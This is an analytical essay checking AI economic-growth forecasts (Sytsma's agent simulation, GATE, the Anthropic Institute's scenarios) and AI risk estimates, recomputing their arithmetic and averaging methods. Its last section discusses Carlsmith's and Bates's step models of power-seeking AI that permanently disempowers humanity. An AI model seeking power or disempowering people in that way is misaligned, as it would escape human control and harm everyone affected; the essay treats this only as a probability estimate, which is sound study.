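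Tool World's second handicap is that the boost from tools, *t*, stays constant for all twenty years, so AI tools never get better. They also help the economy only through research, so an accountant or a nurse gains nothing from them until new ideas arrive. After two decades, Tool World's GDP is only 3% higher than in an economy with no AI. Someone who expects AI tools to keep improving should reject premise 2, which would narrow the gap between the two worlds.

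In about 2% of runs, Tool World comes out ahead, by roughly 0.1 points a year. Sytsma reports that this happens when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. Another reason is probably that Tool World's equation multiplies its human researchers by 1 + *t*, while Agent World's has no such boost, so Agent World can end up with less research when it has very few agents. If so, these runs provide little evidence about whether agents could be bad for growth, because they mostly reflect the odd assumption that people in Agent World stop using AI tools.

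### What the runs add

Nobody could have read the size of the gap off the premises, and this is where running the model helps.

| World | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Across the runs, the median gap between Agent World and Tool World is 2.6 points a year, well below the mean of 3.8, because in some runs the gap is more than 10 points.

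To find the most influential inputs, Sytsma trained a random forest, a type of statistical model, to predict each run's gap from its inputs. He then shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Agents per unit of hardware (*χ*) mattered most, and spending on computing hardware and an agent's worth as a researcher were also important. This ranking is useful for deciding what to study next, but it also means the gap's size depends mainly on inputs he rates as weakly grounded or highly speculative.

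An agent needs 100 petaFLOP-days of computing at the top of the range for *χ* and 1,000 times as much at the bottom. A petaFLOP-day is 10^15 operations a second for a full day. Sytsma cites an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, a working year of 2,087 hours takes 87 petaFLOP-days, so the top of the range roughly corresponds to an agent that computes as fast as a brain and works for a year.

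He doesn't say how his program distributed its draws over this range. If all values were equally likely, about 90% of runs would have a *χ* above 0.001. If each tenfold interval were equally likely, only a third would, and the average gap would be smaller. The toy forecast was similarly sensitive to the shape of its distribution.

A ranking of inputs also depends on how widely each input is allowed to vary. One of the less influential inputs is the extent to which AI researchers make new ideas harder or easier to find. Sytsma lets it vary only between −0.03 and 0.03, and calls this pure speculation too. Yet a change of 0.01 moves the growth gap by nearly a percentage point in the middle of the range, and by up to three points near the ends. With a wider range, this input could have ranked near the top.

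The model has had little validation. Sytsma checks that the economy without AI grows at 1.8% a year, in line with a projection by the Congressional Budget Office. This only compares the model with another forecast, and it doesn't test the part of the model that contains agents. Verification would also be difficult, because the report is inconsistent about some inputs and someone rebuilding the model would have to ask which values the program used. For example, an agent is worth up to 10 researchers in the main text but up to 20 in the table of inputs, and computing hardware loses 10% of its value a year in one place and 15% in the other.

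### Checking the arithmetic

In the report's opening pages, Sytsma writes that the difference of 3.8 points a year "compounds" to make Agent World's economy nearly four times larger by 2045. Elsewhere he gives the figure as three times, and in the results as 3.6 times. The results table shows 3.55.

None of these follows from compounding 3.8 points:

1.038^20 = 2.1

Using the two mean growth rates, 5.8% and 2.0%, gives the same answer:

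(1.058 / 1.020)^20 = 2.1

Sytsma seems to have calculated how much larger Agent World's economy was in each run and then averaged those ratios, which probably explains the discrepancy. This method gives a higher figure than compounding the average gap because growth compounds, so a few very fast runs pull the average up.

An invented example with 13 runs shows that this effect is big enough. Tool World grows by 2% a year in every run. The gap is 2.6 points in the first 12 runs and 18.2 points in the last, so the mean gap is 3.8 and the median is 2.6, as in the report. Agent World ends up 1.65 times as large as Tool World in each of the first 12 runs and 27 times as large in the last. The average of the 13 ratios is 3.6.

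So skewed ratios can explain the 3.6 figure, although the real runs are spread more evenly than these. "Three" and "nearly four" look like loose rounding of the same result, or perhaps of the 3.68 in the comparison with no AI. But in a typical run, with a gap of 2.6 points, Agent World's economy is only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's. A reader who hears "nearly four times larger" will probably assume it describes a typical run.

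The average ratio is also sensitive to extreme runs. Sytsma mentions runs in which Agent World's GDP is several orders of magnitude larger. In a set of 1,000 runs, a single run with a ratio of 1,000 adds 1 to the average. A new set of 1,000 runs could therefore change the 3.6 noticeably while barely changing the median.

### The cost of giving up agents

Sytsma also asks how valuable Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be to justify choosing it. He converts each run's output from 2025 to 2045 into a present value, using a discount rate of 8% a year. He then calculates how much Tool World's output would have to rise for a risk-averse planner to find the two worlds equally good. The required increase is 23%, worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP, if the planner is slightly risk-averse, and 10%, worth 1.2 times 2025 GDP, if she is very risk-averse.

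Caution greatly lowers the estimated loss from giving up agents, even though the agents are safe by assumption. A cautious planner gives more weight to bad outcomes, and the worst outcomes in these runs are ones where agents add little to growth. No run contains a catastrophe, so her caution covers only the risk of slow growth.

The conclusion depends on premise 5. Suppose, as an invented example, that Agent World carried some risk of a disaster that destroyed 90% of the present value of its output. For a planner with the second-lowest dislike of risk that Sytsma considers, who needs a boost of 21%, a disaster risk of about 8% would make the two worlds equally good. At a higher risk, she would choose Tool World. The simulation does not show whether the real risk is above or below 8%.

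Sytsma calls the other benefits Tool World would need "relatively modest", since preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth far more than one or two years of GDP. He also notes that the figures stop at 2045. If the difference in growth continued after that, those benefits would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

He then estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60% of 2025 GDP, or 5% a month. From this he concludes that safety measures causing more than about 24 months of delay would cost more than the cautious planner's threshold. But his method moves all growth after the takeoff forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. For an economy that grows by 2% a year with no agents, the same method gives about 20% of GDP. Roughly a third of the value he attributes to an earlier takeoff may therefore not come from agents.

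Grouping Sytsma's runs by the share of researchers who are agents cannot show what would happen if a government raised that share while everything else stayed the same. He finds very fast growth only where the share is above 90%, and also suggests that countries which adopt agents partially may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But nobody in the model chooses the share. It is high in runs where the program happened to draw cheap, capable agents and heavy spending on hardware, and those same draws make growth fast.

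### The case for modelling extremes

Sytsma doesn't present either world as a prediction. He argues that people mostly debate tools and agents in terms of values, and that it helps to know how much money is at stake. He sets safety aside to isolate the economic benefits of agents, and writes that the case for Tool World gets stronger if nobody can make agents safe. This is a reasonable way to estimate one side of a cost-benefit comparison, as long as nobody mistakes it for the whole comparison.

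He also argues that the two extremes bound what could happen, so reality will probably fall between them. This is less convincing, because the worlds differ in how much AI does on its own, and a real economy could fall outside them for other reasons. Mass unemployment or an accident could leave a country with agents poorer than Tool World. In the other direction, Sytsma mentions that AI might become thousands of times more efficient than people at some tasks, which his ranges exclude. Even within the model, an average over 1,000 runs isn't an upper bound.

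Sytsma lists many limitations of his model. It has a single economy, so it leaves out trade, competition between countries and war. Workers who lose their jobs to agents find other uses for their time without any unemployment or unrest. Some runs contain billions of agents, but the model has no explicit limit on the electricity to run them. Sytsma thinks his simplifications probably make agents look better than they would be.

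The growth forecast's most important limitation is premise 3, that agents are perfect substitutes for people. Sytsma chose this premise partly to get a high estimate for Agent World, and he cites studies suggesting that current AI complements human workers instead of replacing them. If some essential work still needs people, the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World as it does in Tool World, and much of the 3.8-point gap would disappear.

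## Comparing growth models built on different assumptions

Sytsma's 1,000 runs varied the inputs to his model, but every run kept the equation that lets an AI agent replace a person in any job. The second check on a forecast is to change an equation like that and see whether the conclusion still holds. Modellers can do this by rewriting part of their program, while everyone else can compare models that different people have built to answer the same question and work out which equations account for the differences in their results.

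AI's effect on growth is a good subject for this check because the published figures differ so widely. AI Frontiers contrasts Acemoglu's estimate of well under 1% over ten years with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by as much as 18% a year.

### How well one task can replace another

Most growth models of AI treat the economy as a collection of tasks. If AI makes some tasks very cheap, the effect on total output depends on how easily those tasks can replace others. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures this as the percentage change in the relative amounts of two tasks when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another. If *σ* is 2, people use about 20% more of it relative to the other, and its share of spending rises. If *σ* is 0.5, they use only about 5% more, and its share falls.

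Tasks with an elasticity below 1 are complements. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls them weak links. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he argues that the tasks people still do will hold back an economy in which machines do the rest.

The usual formula is:

output = (average of *y*^*ρ* over all tasks)^(1/*ρ*), where *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*)

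Here *y* is the amount of each task done. In an invented economy, people at first do every task and divide their time evenly among them. AI then takes over some tasks and does unlimited amounts of them for free, while the workers move to the remaining tasks. If *a* is the share of tasks AI has taken over, output rises by a factor of (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)).

| Elasticity of substitution | AI does 30% of tasks | AI does 50% | AI does 90% |
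|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.4 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.61 | 2.5 times | 5.8 times | about 350 times |
| 0.8 | 5.9 times | 32 times | 100,000 times |

With an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no ceiling once AI does any task for free. Below 1, a ceiling remains until AI does everything, and its height is extremely sensitive to the exact elasticity, which economists have not established. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Their figure goes back to a study by Anders Humlum of only three broad groups of occupations. Epoch AI's default *ρ* in *GATE* is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61.

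The table gives levels of output, but the growth rate also depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks. With an elasticity of 0.61, increasing the automated share of tasks from 10% to 30% raises the ceiling on output by a factor of 1.9. This allows growth of 17% a year if the increase takes four years, but only 3% if it takes twenty. A forecaster can therefore accept strong bottlenecks and still predict very fast growth if she expects fast enough automation.

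### GATE: compute, automation and reinvestment

Acemoglu entered the share of tasks that AI affects as an input. In *GATE*, that share comes out of the calculation. The model runs in a loop:

1. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The money for AI pays for chips, factories and data centres, and for research into better hardware and software.
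2. This spending adds to the stock of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are.
3. Part of the compute trains AI systems. More training compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks.
4. The rest runs "digital workers", which do those tasks alongside human workers, capital and natural resources.
5. Output rises, and the planner reinvests some of it in AI.

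The planner makes these choices to maximize a representative household's consumption over time, discounting future consumption. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop.

In *GATE*, annual growth during automation is roughly 6% to 60%, or 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%. Even with modest returns to research, the model's world economy can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This second result depends heavily on the Epoch AI researchers' assumption that any task becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation.

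Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they call explosive, requires AI to automate 50% to 70% of tasks. They then changed three of the model's assumptions. In the first change, developers ignore some of the benefits their research brings to others, so they invest less. In the second, investors don't know whether AI will ever automate more than 30% of tasks. In the third, workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks. With all three changes, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, but it still becomes explosive around full automation.

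This check shows that the acceleration doesn't depend on those three simplifications. But every version also assumes that a digital worker can replace a person at any task without a robot or other equipment, and that a single planner controls investment. Agreement between the versions is not evidence for these shared assumptions.

Potlogea and Ho were reluctant to add more bottlenecks because doing so might force a particular result. This worry is reasonable, but leaving a bottleneck out also affects the result.

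### A default result its builders don't believe

With its default settings, the model gives world growth of 23% in 2027. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) each put the chance of this at around one in a thousand. They point out that nearly every part of the world economy would have to speed up within two years, including housing, mining by hand and low-paid cleaning work. Potlogea and Ho confirm the 23% figure and also call it "extremely unlikely".

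For comparison, Fortune (2026) put global growth at 3.5% in an article about a Bank of America report. The report estimated AI's effect on the economy so far at 0.1%.

In its guide to the model, Epoch AI explains that the outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, and advises users to check whether a strange result persists when they change the settings slightly. This leaves users to do part of the verification described earlier.

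With the model's default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, according to Potlogea and Ho. Epoch AI describes 10% of world output as about 50 times what the world was investing in computing power, which implies that real investment was about 0.2%. As a description of 2025, the planner's investment is therefore more than 100 times too high. Assuming that developers ignore benefits to others barely changes the modeled investment, and adding investor uncertainty as well lowers it only to about 15% of world output.

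Potlogea and Ho don't know why the gap is so large. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may see flaws in the model, but they also take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They could be right, because the model's planner does what would be best for an imaginary household, and real investors may not. But if the investment figure is how much the world should invest, the growth that follows from it isn't a forecast of what will happen.

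A main premise of the forecast of 23% growth in 2027 is that the world spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, which it did not. If growth in 2027 were 3% or 4%, we would therefore learn little about the rest of the model, such as its assumption about how much compute it takes to automate a task. Testing those parts would require running the model with the investment that actually took place and comparing the resulting automation and growth with data.

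### What outside readers made of GATE

Benzell and Fradkin are most critical of the step from compute to automation. In the model, the share of tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and Benzell sees no real justification for that shape. He also couldn't tell where the model's builders got their starting assumption that machines already do 10% of tasks. Both economists doubt that a single elasticity of substitution can hold for every pair of tasks, since that would mean hedge trimming and bus driving replace each other as well as any other two tasks do. Fradkin adds that macroeconomists routinely make this assumption.

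An outside review on Epoch AI's website is much more favourable and recommends publication. The reviewer praises the separate treatment of hardware and software, since better software speeds up every existing chip while better hardware helps only new ones. His one real disagreement is with treating digital workers as labour that an economy can accumulate. He thinks it accumulates algorithms, software and specialised equipment instead. He also considers the model's fixed elasticity a significant limitation. AI that handles routine work today makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a better system might later replace or supervise her. He thinks many of the model's results could be fragile if the relationship between people and AI changes in this way. He would also like the model to include new tasks that appear as AI takes over old ones, and the effects of taxes, subsidies and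 AI's harms on investment.

GATE's builders acknowledge many of these limits. The model leaves out the supply of training data and technical progress outside AI, and its list of tasks never grows. Potlogea and Ho also note that some AI researchers find it too conservative, because AI could improve its own software without more chips. They find it reassuring that criticism comes from both sides, but it is only mildly reassuring, because two groups can object to different equations and both be right.

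### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The model by Korinek and colleagues covers the US economy up to 2030. Unlike in GATE, the user decides how capable AI becomes, and the program calculates the consequences. The model comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject. Jones has been a paid employee there since the end of June 2026.

The first step is close to Acemoglu's formula:

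TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per task

In the middle scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is a logarithm and means that a worker or machine gets 57% more done.)

The equations below include what Acemoglu left out. When AI is used for a task, it either augments a worker, who gets more done, or automates the task, so that capital does it alone. The productivity gain is the same in both cases, but automation moves the entire wage for the task to the owners of capital, even if the cost saving is small.

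Automation also raises the rental price of capital, and the amount of capital grows by 3% for every 1% increase in that price. If unlimited capital were available at the old price, the whole productivity gain would go to wages, but because it isn't, capital owners keep part of the gain. The extra capital also explains why GDP rises more than TFP. In the middle scenario, AI raises TFP by 3.1%, the capital stock by 13.8% and GDP by 8.3%. Acemoglu's 0.66% is a TFP figure, so comparing it with the 8.3% rise in GDP would exaggerate the disagreement.

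Finally, workers who lose cognitive jobs have to search for new ones. The model divides occupations into cognitive ones, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers, and all others, which AI does not directly affect. In the mildest scenario, searching in the other group is only 17% as effective as searching in one's own, and in the most extreme, 4%.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
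|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
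| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use. In the model, the median respondent's answers produced a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the middle scenario. This match isn't evidence that the middle scenario is likely, because the inputs are opinions.

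Some results depend less on a model's assumptions than others. Korinek and colleagues assume that half the gap between cognitive wages and the level that would clear the market closes each year, though economists don't agree on this number. In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are then unemployed. If wages adjusted at once, only 2.6% would be unemployed, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If a tenth of the gap closed each year, wages would be 2.8% higher than without AI and unemployment would be 24%. GDP changes much less, from 37% above the no-AI path to 29% above it. Cognitive workers lose heavily in all three versions, but whether they lose mainly pay or jobs depends on how fast wages are assumed to adjust.

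The supply of capital matters even more for wages. If capital responds a third as strongly as in the main version, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2% lower than without AI, instead of 9.7% higher. With unlimited capital, it is 30.1% higher. AI therefore raises average wages in all three scenarios in the main version of the model, but not under every assumption about capital supply.

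Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from economists who read an early draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all.

### Comparing the two models

With its default settings, GATE projects a growth rate for 2027 that is more than four times the rate for 2030 in the Anthropic Institute's middle scenario. Most of this gap comes from differences other than the elasticity of substitution. In the invented economy above, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.61 raises the ceiling only from 2.0 to 2.5 times when AI does 30% of tasks.

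| | *GATE*, default version | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of automation | Follows from investment in compute | The user enters it |
| Physical tasks | AI can do them without robots | AI does not do them by 2030 |
| Investment | A planner with foresight chooses it | Capital grows faster than it would without AI only if its return rises |
| Effect of higher output on automation | More money for AI, so more automation | None |
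| Displaced workers | Move to other tasks at once | Search for jobs and may stay unemployed |

Neither model contains the other, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the gap each row explains. A useful test would be to put GATE's automation path into the Anthropic Institute's equations. The disagreement would mostly be about how fast AI will spread if growth stayed high, and about capital, physical work and job search if growth fell sharply.

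### Why faster research adds so little

Korinek and colleagues find that even in the extreme scenario, AI speeds up innovation so little that the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, a result they call surprising. Most of this result follows from four premises, so it is weaker evidence against an AI-driven explosion of discoveries than it might seem.

- Research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so an economy that is 32% larger does 32% more research. Research also uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, which means that physical work AI can't do holds it back.
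- New ideas get harder to find. If research effort stays 1% higher for good, the stock of ideas ends up only 0.35% larger.
- The model stops in 2030. The extra research in the extreme scenario would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10% larger, but this takes decades.
- New ideas don't make AI any better or help it automate more tasks.

If AI multiplied research effort by ten (an invented figure), then under the same equation the growth of ideas would rise from 1.67% a year to 16.7% at first, and the stock of ideas would eventually be 2.2 times as large as it would otherwise have been. So diminishing returns alone don't keep the effect small. It stays small largely because of the premise that AI can't raise research by a larger percentage than it raises GDP. Anyone who expects AI to do most laboratory work long before it does most work in the economy should reject that premise.

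The 0.6% in the fourth premise covers only what AI adds to ideas in general. It leaves out the effects of AI improving itself, which Anthropic's web page says the extreme scenario would probably require. Korinek and colleagues assume those effects directly, as part of the productivity gain per task.

The team writes that its model cannot produce the explosive acceleration found in a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which research drives the growth, and that its own estimate of the effect is probably a lower bound. More than one outside reader also told the team that it may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anton Korinek worked on both models, and their results are compatible because each is conditional on different equations.

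### Will growth reach double digits?

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "Probably not." They are responding to predictions from people in the AI industry, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing very quickly, but they argue that the economic forces behind GDP growth will delay the effect by "long and variable lags". They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even at 4.5% a year, an economy would nearly double in 15 years, compared with growing by about a third at 2% and quadrupling at 10%.

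Jones takes a similar view of the near term. He notes that US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, semiconductors and the internet, and expects weak links to delay AI's effects. Over several decades, though, he thinks growth could pass 5% a year if AI automates almost every weak link.

Moll and Imas also point out that the Anthropic Institute's model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. That scenario has no probability attached, so it can't show that such growth is unlikely, but it does show how much AI use would have to increase. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for 10% of the work in them, or 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, the share of all work done with AI reaches 30% by the start of 2030, about 21 times as much in three and a half years. However, growth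 reaches 15.4% in that scenario without robots and with almost no help from faster research.

The best case for the other side is an earlier one by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who argue that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times faster. Companies can produce AI workers far more quickly than a population grows. These workers would also produce ideas that make all other workers more productive, so doubling the inputs could more than double output. And if AI automated many tasks quickly, output would jump. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

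In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu says that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. His opponent warns that the further people take a model from the conditions it was built to explain, the more likely it is that one of its simplifications will matter. For example, catch-up growth shows that a country can build factories and roads that quickly, but those countries could mostly copy existing technology from elsewhere.

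The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu's claim is conditional on AI that can replace people in most work, while Moll and Imas make a forecast for the next 10 to 15 years. They could both be right if such AI arrives late, or if it arrives soon but companies need years to build enough data centres, robots and power plants. A defence of double-digit growth by 2040 therefore has to justify when the AI will arrive and how quickly companies can build, as well as the growth equations.

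### Which of these quantities people can measure

AI Frontiers recommends checking which assumptions hold in the real economy instead of guessing about the future. This is already partly possible for the inputs to the Anthropic Institute's model.

| Quantity | Evidence so far | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 14%, from how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude at work | One company's product stands in for all AI |
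| Share of those tasks done with AI | 10%, a judgement informed by surveys in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 | A firm that uses AI may use it for very little |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% to 57%, from field trials and leading firms | An estimate from conversations with Claude implies a fivefold gain |
| Share of AI use that automates | About half in Claude's chat app and three-quarters when other software calls Claude | Delegating a task to AI does not always replace a worker |
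| Ease of changing occupations | One in seven people who find a job move between the two groups | AI has not yet displaced many workers at once |
| New tasks for people | About as many as automated tasks from 1947 to 1987, and half as many from 1987 to 2017 | AI may create fewer, or none |

The productivity gain deserves the most attention, because the two kinds of evidence for it differ so much. Trials measure what workers produce, but they cover few jobs and often test older AI systems. Estimates from conversations cover many more tasks but may miss the time people spend checking and correcting the output. Larger trials with current systems would narrow this gap.

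The elasticity of substitution is much harder to measure. Economists can study how firms responded when some kinds of work became cheaper, but growth will eventually depend on the last tasks that AI can't do, and nobody knows yet which those are. A good estimate for office and manual work today might be wrong for those tasks.

GATE's premise that enough compute will automate any task is even harder to test. It fits both the tasks AI has mastered and those it still fails at, since the latter might just need more compute. The premise becomes testable only when someone specifies how much compute a particular task will take.

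## Checking the inputs of a risk estimate and how they depend on one another

Economists can look for the inputs to a growth model in surveys and trials, although those inputs are often uncertain. People who estimate the chance that AI will cause a disaster have much less evidence to use, since the disaster and most of the steps towards it have never happened. They usually split the path to the disaster into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. A Monte Carlo simulation draws each probability from a range instead of using a single value.

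Checking a risk estimate requires knowing where each input came from and how the program draws its values. If the program draws each input separately, the modeller has assumed that a high value for one does not affect the likely values of the others. This assumption rarely appears in a table of inputs, and it can change the result by a factor of ten.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. (An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential.) He gave one probability for each of six steps:

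1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act with advanced skill: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use it: 80%.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%.
5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.

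0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05

Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate here because each is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The 40% in step 5, for example, applies only to a world where power-seeking systems are already doing great damage. Someone who instead entered an estimate of step 5's probability for the world in general would get a total that is too low.

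Carlsmith's 5% is a single calculation with no ranges, and he later raised it to about 10%.

### Bates's simulation

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) turned a version of these steps into a Monte Carlo simulation. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that put the risk at 15% and said an estimate of 3% would change its plans considerably. The contest was about the risk once someone has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks), so Bates dropped Carlsmith's first step. He also added a step to exclude disasters that people cause deliberately.

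He got his inputs from a survey of 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
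| It gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Respondents' direct estimate of the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The two groups differ most on whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. Bates attributes almost all of the difference in the products to this step. On a logarithmic scale, as with the two productivity forecasts, this step accounts for about 60% of the difference, and the step on deliberate misuse accounts for a little over 20%.

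In each run, his program separately picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions, then multiplied the six answers. He borrowed this method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who had used it to study why we see no signs of aliens. In about half of his 5,000 runs the risk was below 3%, and in about 5% of them it was 50% or more. His headline figure was 1.6%.

He explains that low and high draws don't cancel each other out. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and even a draw of 100% for the last step can't raise it. This explains why so many runs end up with a low risk, but it doesn't follow that the probability of a catastrophe is 1.6%.

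### Which average gives the probability

Suppose an insurer covers 300 houses. A hundred of them have a 60% chance of flooding this year and the other 200 have a 0.1% chance, but the insurer can't tell which are which. It should expect about 60 floods, so it should put the chance that any given house floods at about 20%, the simple mean of the 300 risks. The median risk is 0.1%, and the geometric mean (the 300th root of the product of all the risks) is 0.8%. Premiums based on either would be far too low to cover the expected claims.

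Likewise, if every simulation run is equally likely to describe the real world, the probability of a catastrophe is the mean of the risks across the runs. In Bates's simulation, that mean is about 9.6%, six times his headline figure.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. For two forecasts of 50% and 99%, the simple mean is 74.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 91%, because it gives more weight to the forecast near certainty. Some forecasters prefer this average for combining the views of people who have each considered the whole question. Each run in this simulation instead joins one person's answer about incentives to another's answer about containment, a combination that possibly nobody believes.

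Averaging odds also makes the result sensitive to how people enter extreme answers. Answers of 0% and 100% have no usable odds, so Bates changed them to 1% and 99%. He admits that a respondent who wrote 99.9% then counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. Replacing the zeros with 0.1% instead would have barely changed the simple mean but lowered the geometric mean more.

When a program draws each step's probability independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the steps' means, however wide the ranges are, so uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower the mean either. The simulation's mean is lower than the table's 18.7% mainly because the table averages odds and the simulation averages probabilities.

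The median is useful for a different purpose. If about half the runs have a risk below 3% and a few have a very high one, it could be valuable to find out whether the actual risk is low or high before spending a lot on protection. Bates recommends finding this out first, and his advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

### Drawing the steps separately or together

The mean is the right average, but it can still be wrong if the program ignores links between the steps. In an invented example, a harm needs five steps, each with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. The modeller thinks both values are equally likely, so the average for each step is 0.5.

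If the program draws each step separately, the mean risk is 0.5^5, or 3.1%. But perhaps one shared factor determines all five values. For instance, AI might turn out to be either very good or very bad at everything an attacker needs. Then all five steps have a probability of 0.9 in half the runs and 0.1 in the other half:

(0.9^5 + 0.1^5) / 2 = 29.5%

The middle column below shows a weaker link. The shared factor gives each step an 80% chance of taking its higher value in half the runs and a 20% chance in the other half, so any two steps have a correlation of 0.36.

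| | Separate draws | Weak link | One shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 3.1% | 11.2% | 29.5% |
| Geometric mean of the risks | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Share of runs with a risk of 0.081% or less | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of runs with a risk of 59% | 3% | 16% | 50% |

Even the weak link more than triples the risk. The geometric mean doesn't change at all, and in every column half the runs have a risk of at most 0.081%. A modeller who reports only these figures could therefore miss a tenfold difference in the probability of the harm. (The geometric mean of the odds does change, but only from 0.25% to 0.38%.)

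Carlsmith made each step conditional on the earlier ones, so multiplying is correct for a single set of values. But the modeller still has to decide whether a high value for step 3 makes a high value for step 4 more likely. One way to decide is to imagine learning the true value for one step and ask whether it would change your estimate for another. If you learned that safe AI was very hard to build, you might well expect more damage from the systems in use.

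In Bates's survey, people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others, but his program removed this correlation by combining answers from different respondents. When he instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the simple mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, above the Future Fund's 15%. The geometric mean of the odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. He concluded that the correlations did not invalidate his approach, which is more plausible for the geometric mean than for the simple mean.

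Links between inputs can also make a risk lower than it appears when the inputs are drawn separately. Suppose an attacker has two routes and needs only one to work, and each route's probability of working is either 0.9 or 0.1, as before. If the two probabilities are drawn separately, the chance that at least one route works is 75%. If a shared factor sets both, the chance is 59%, because the routes tend to fail together.

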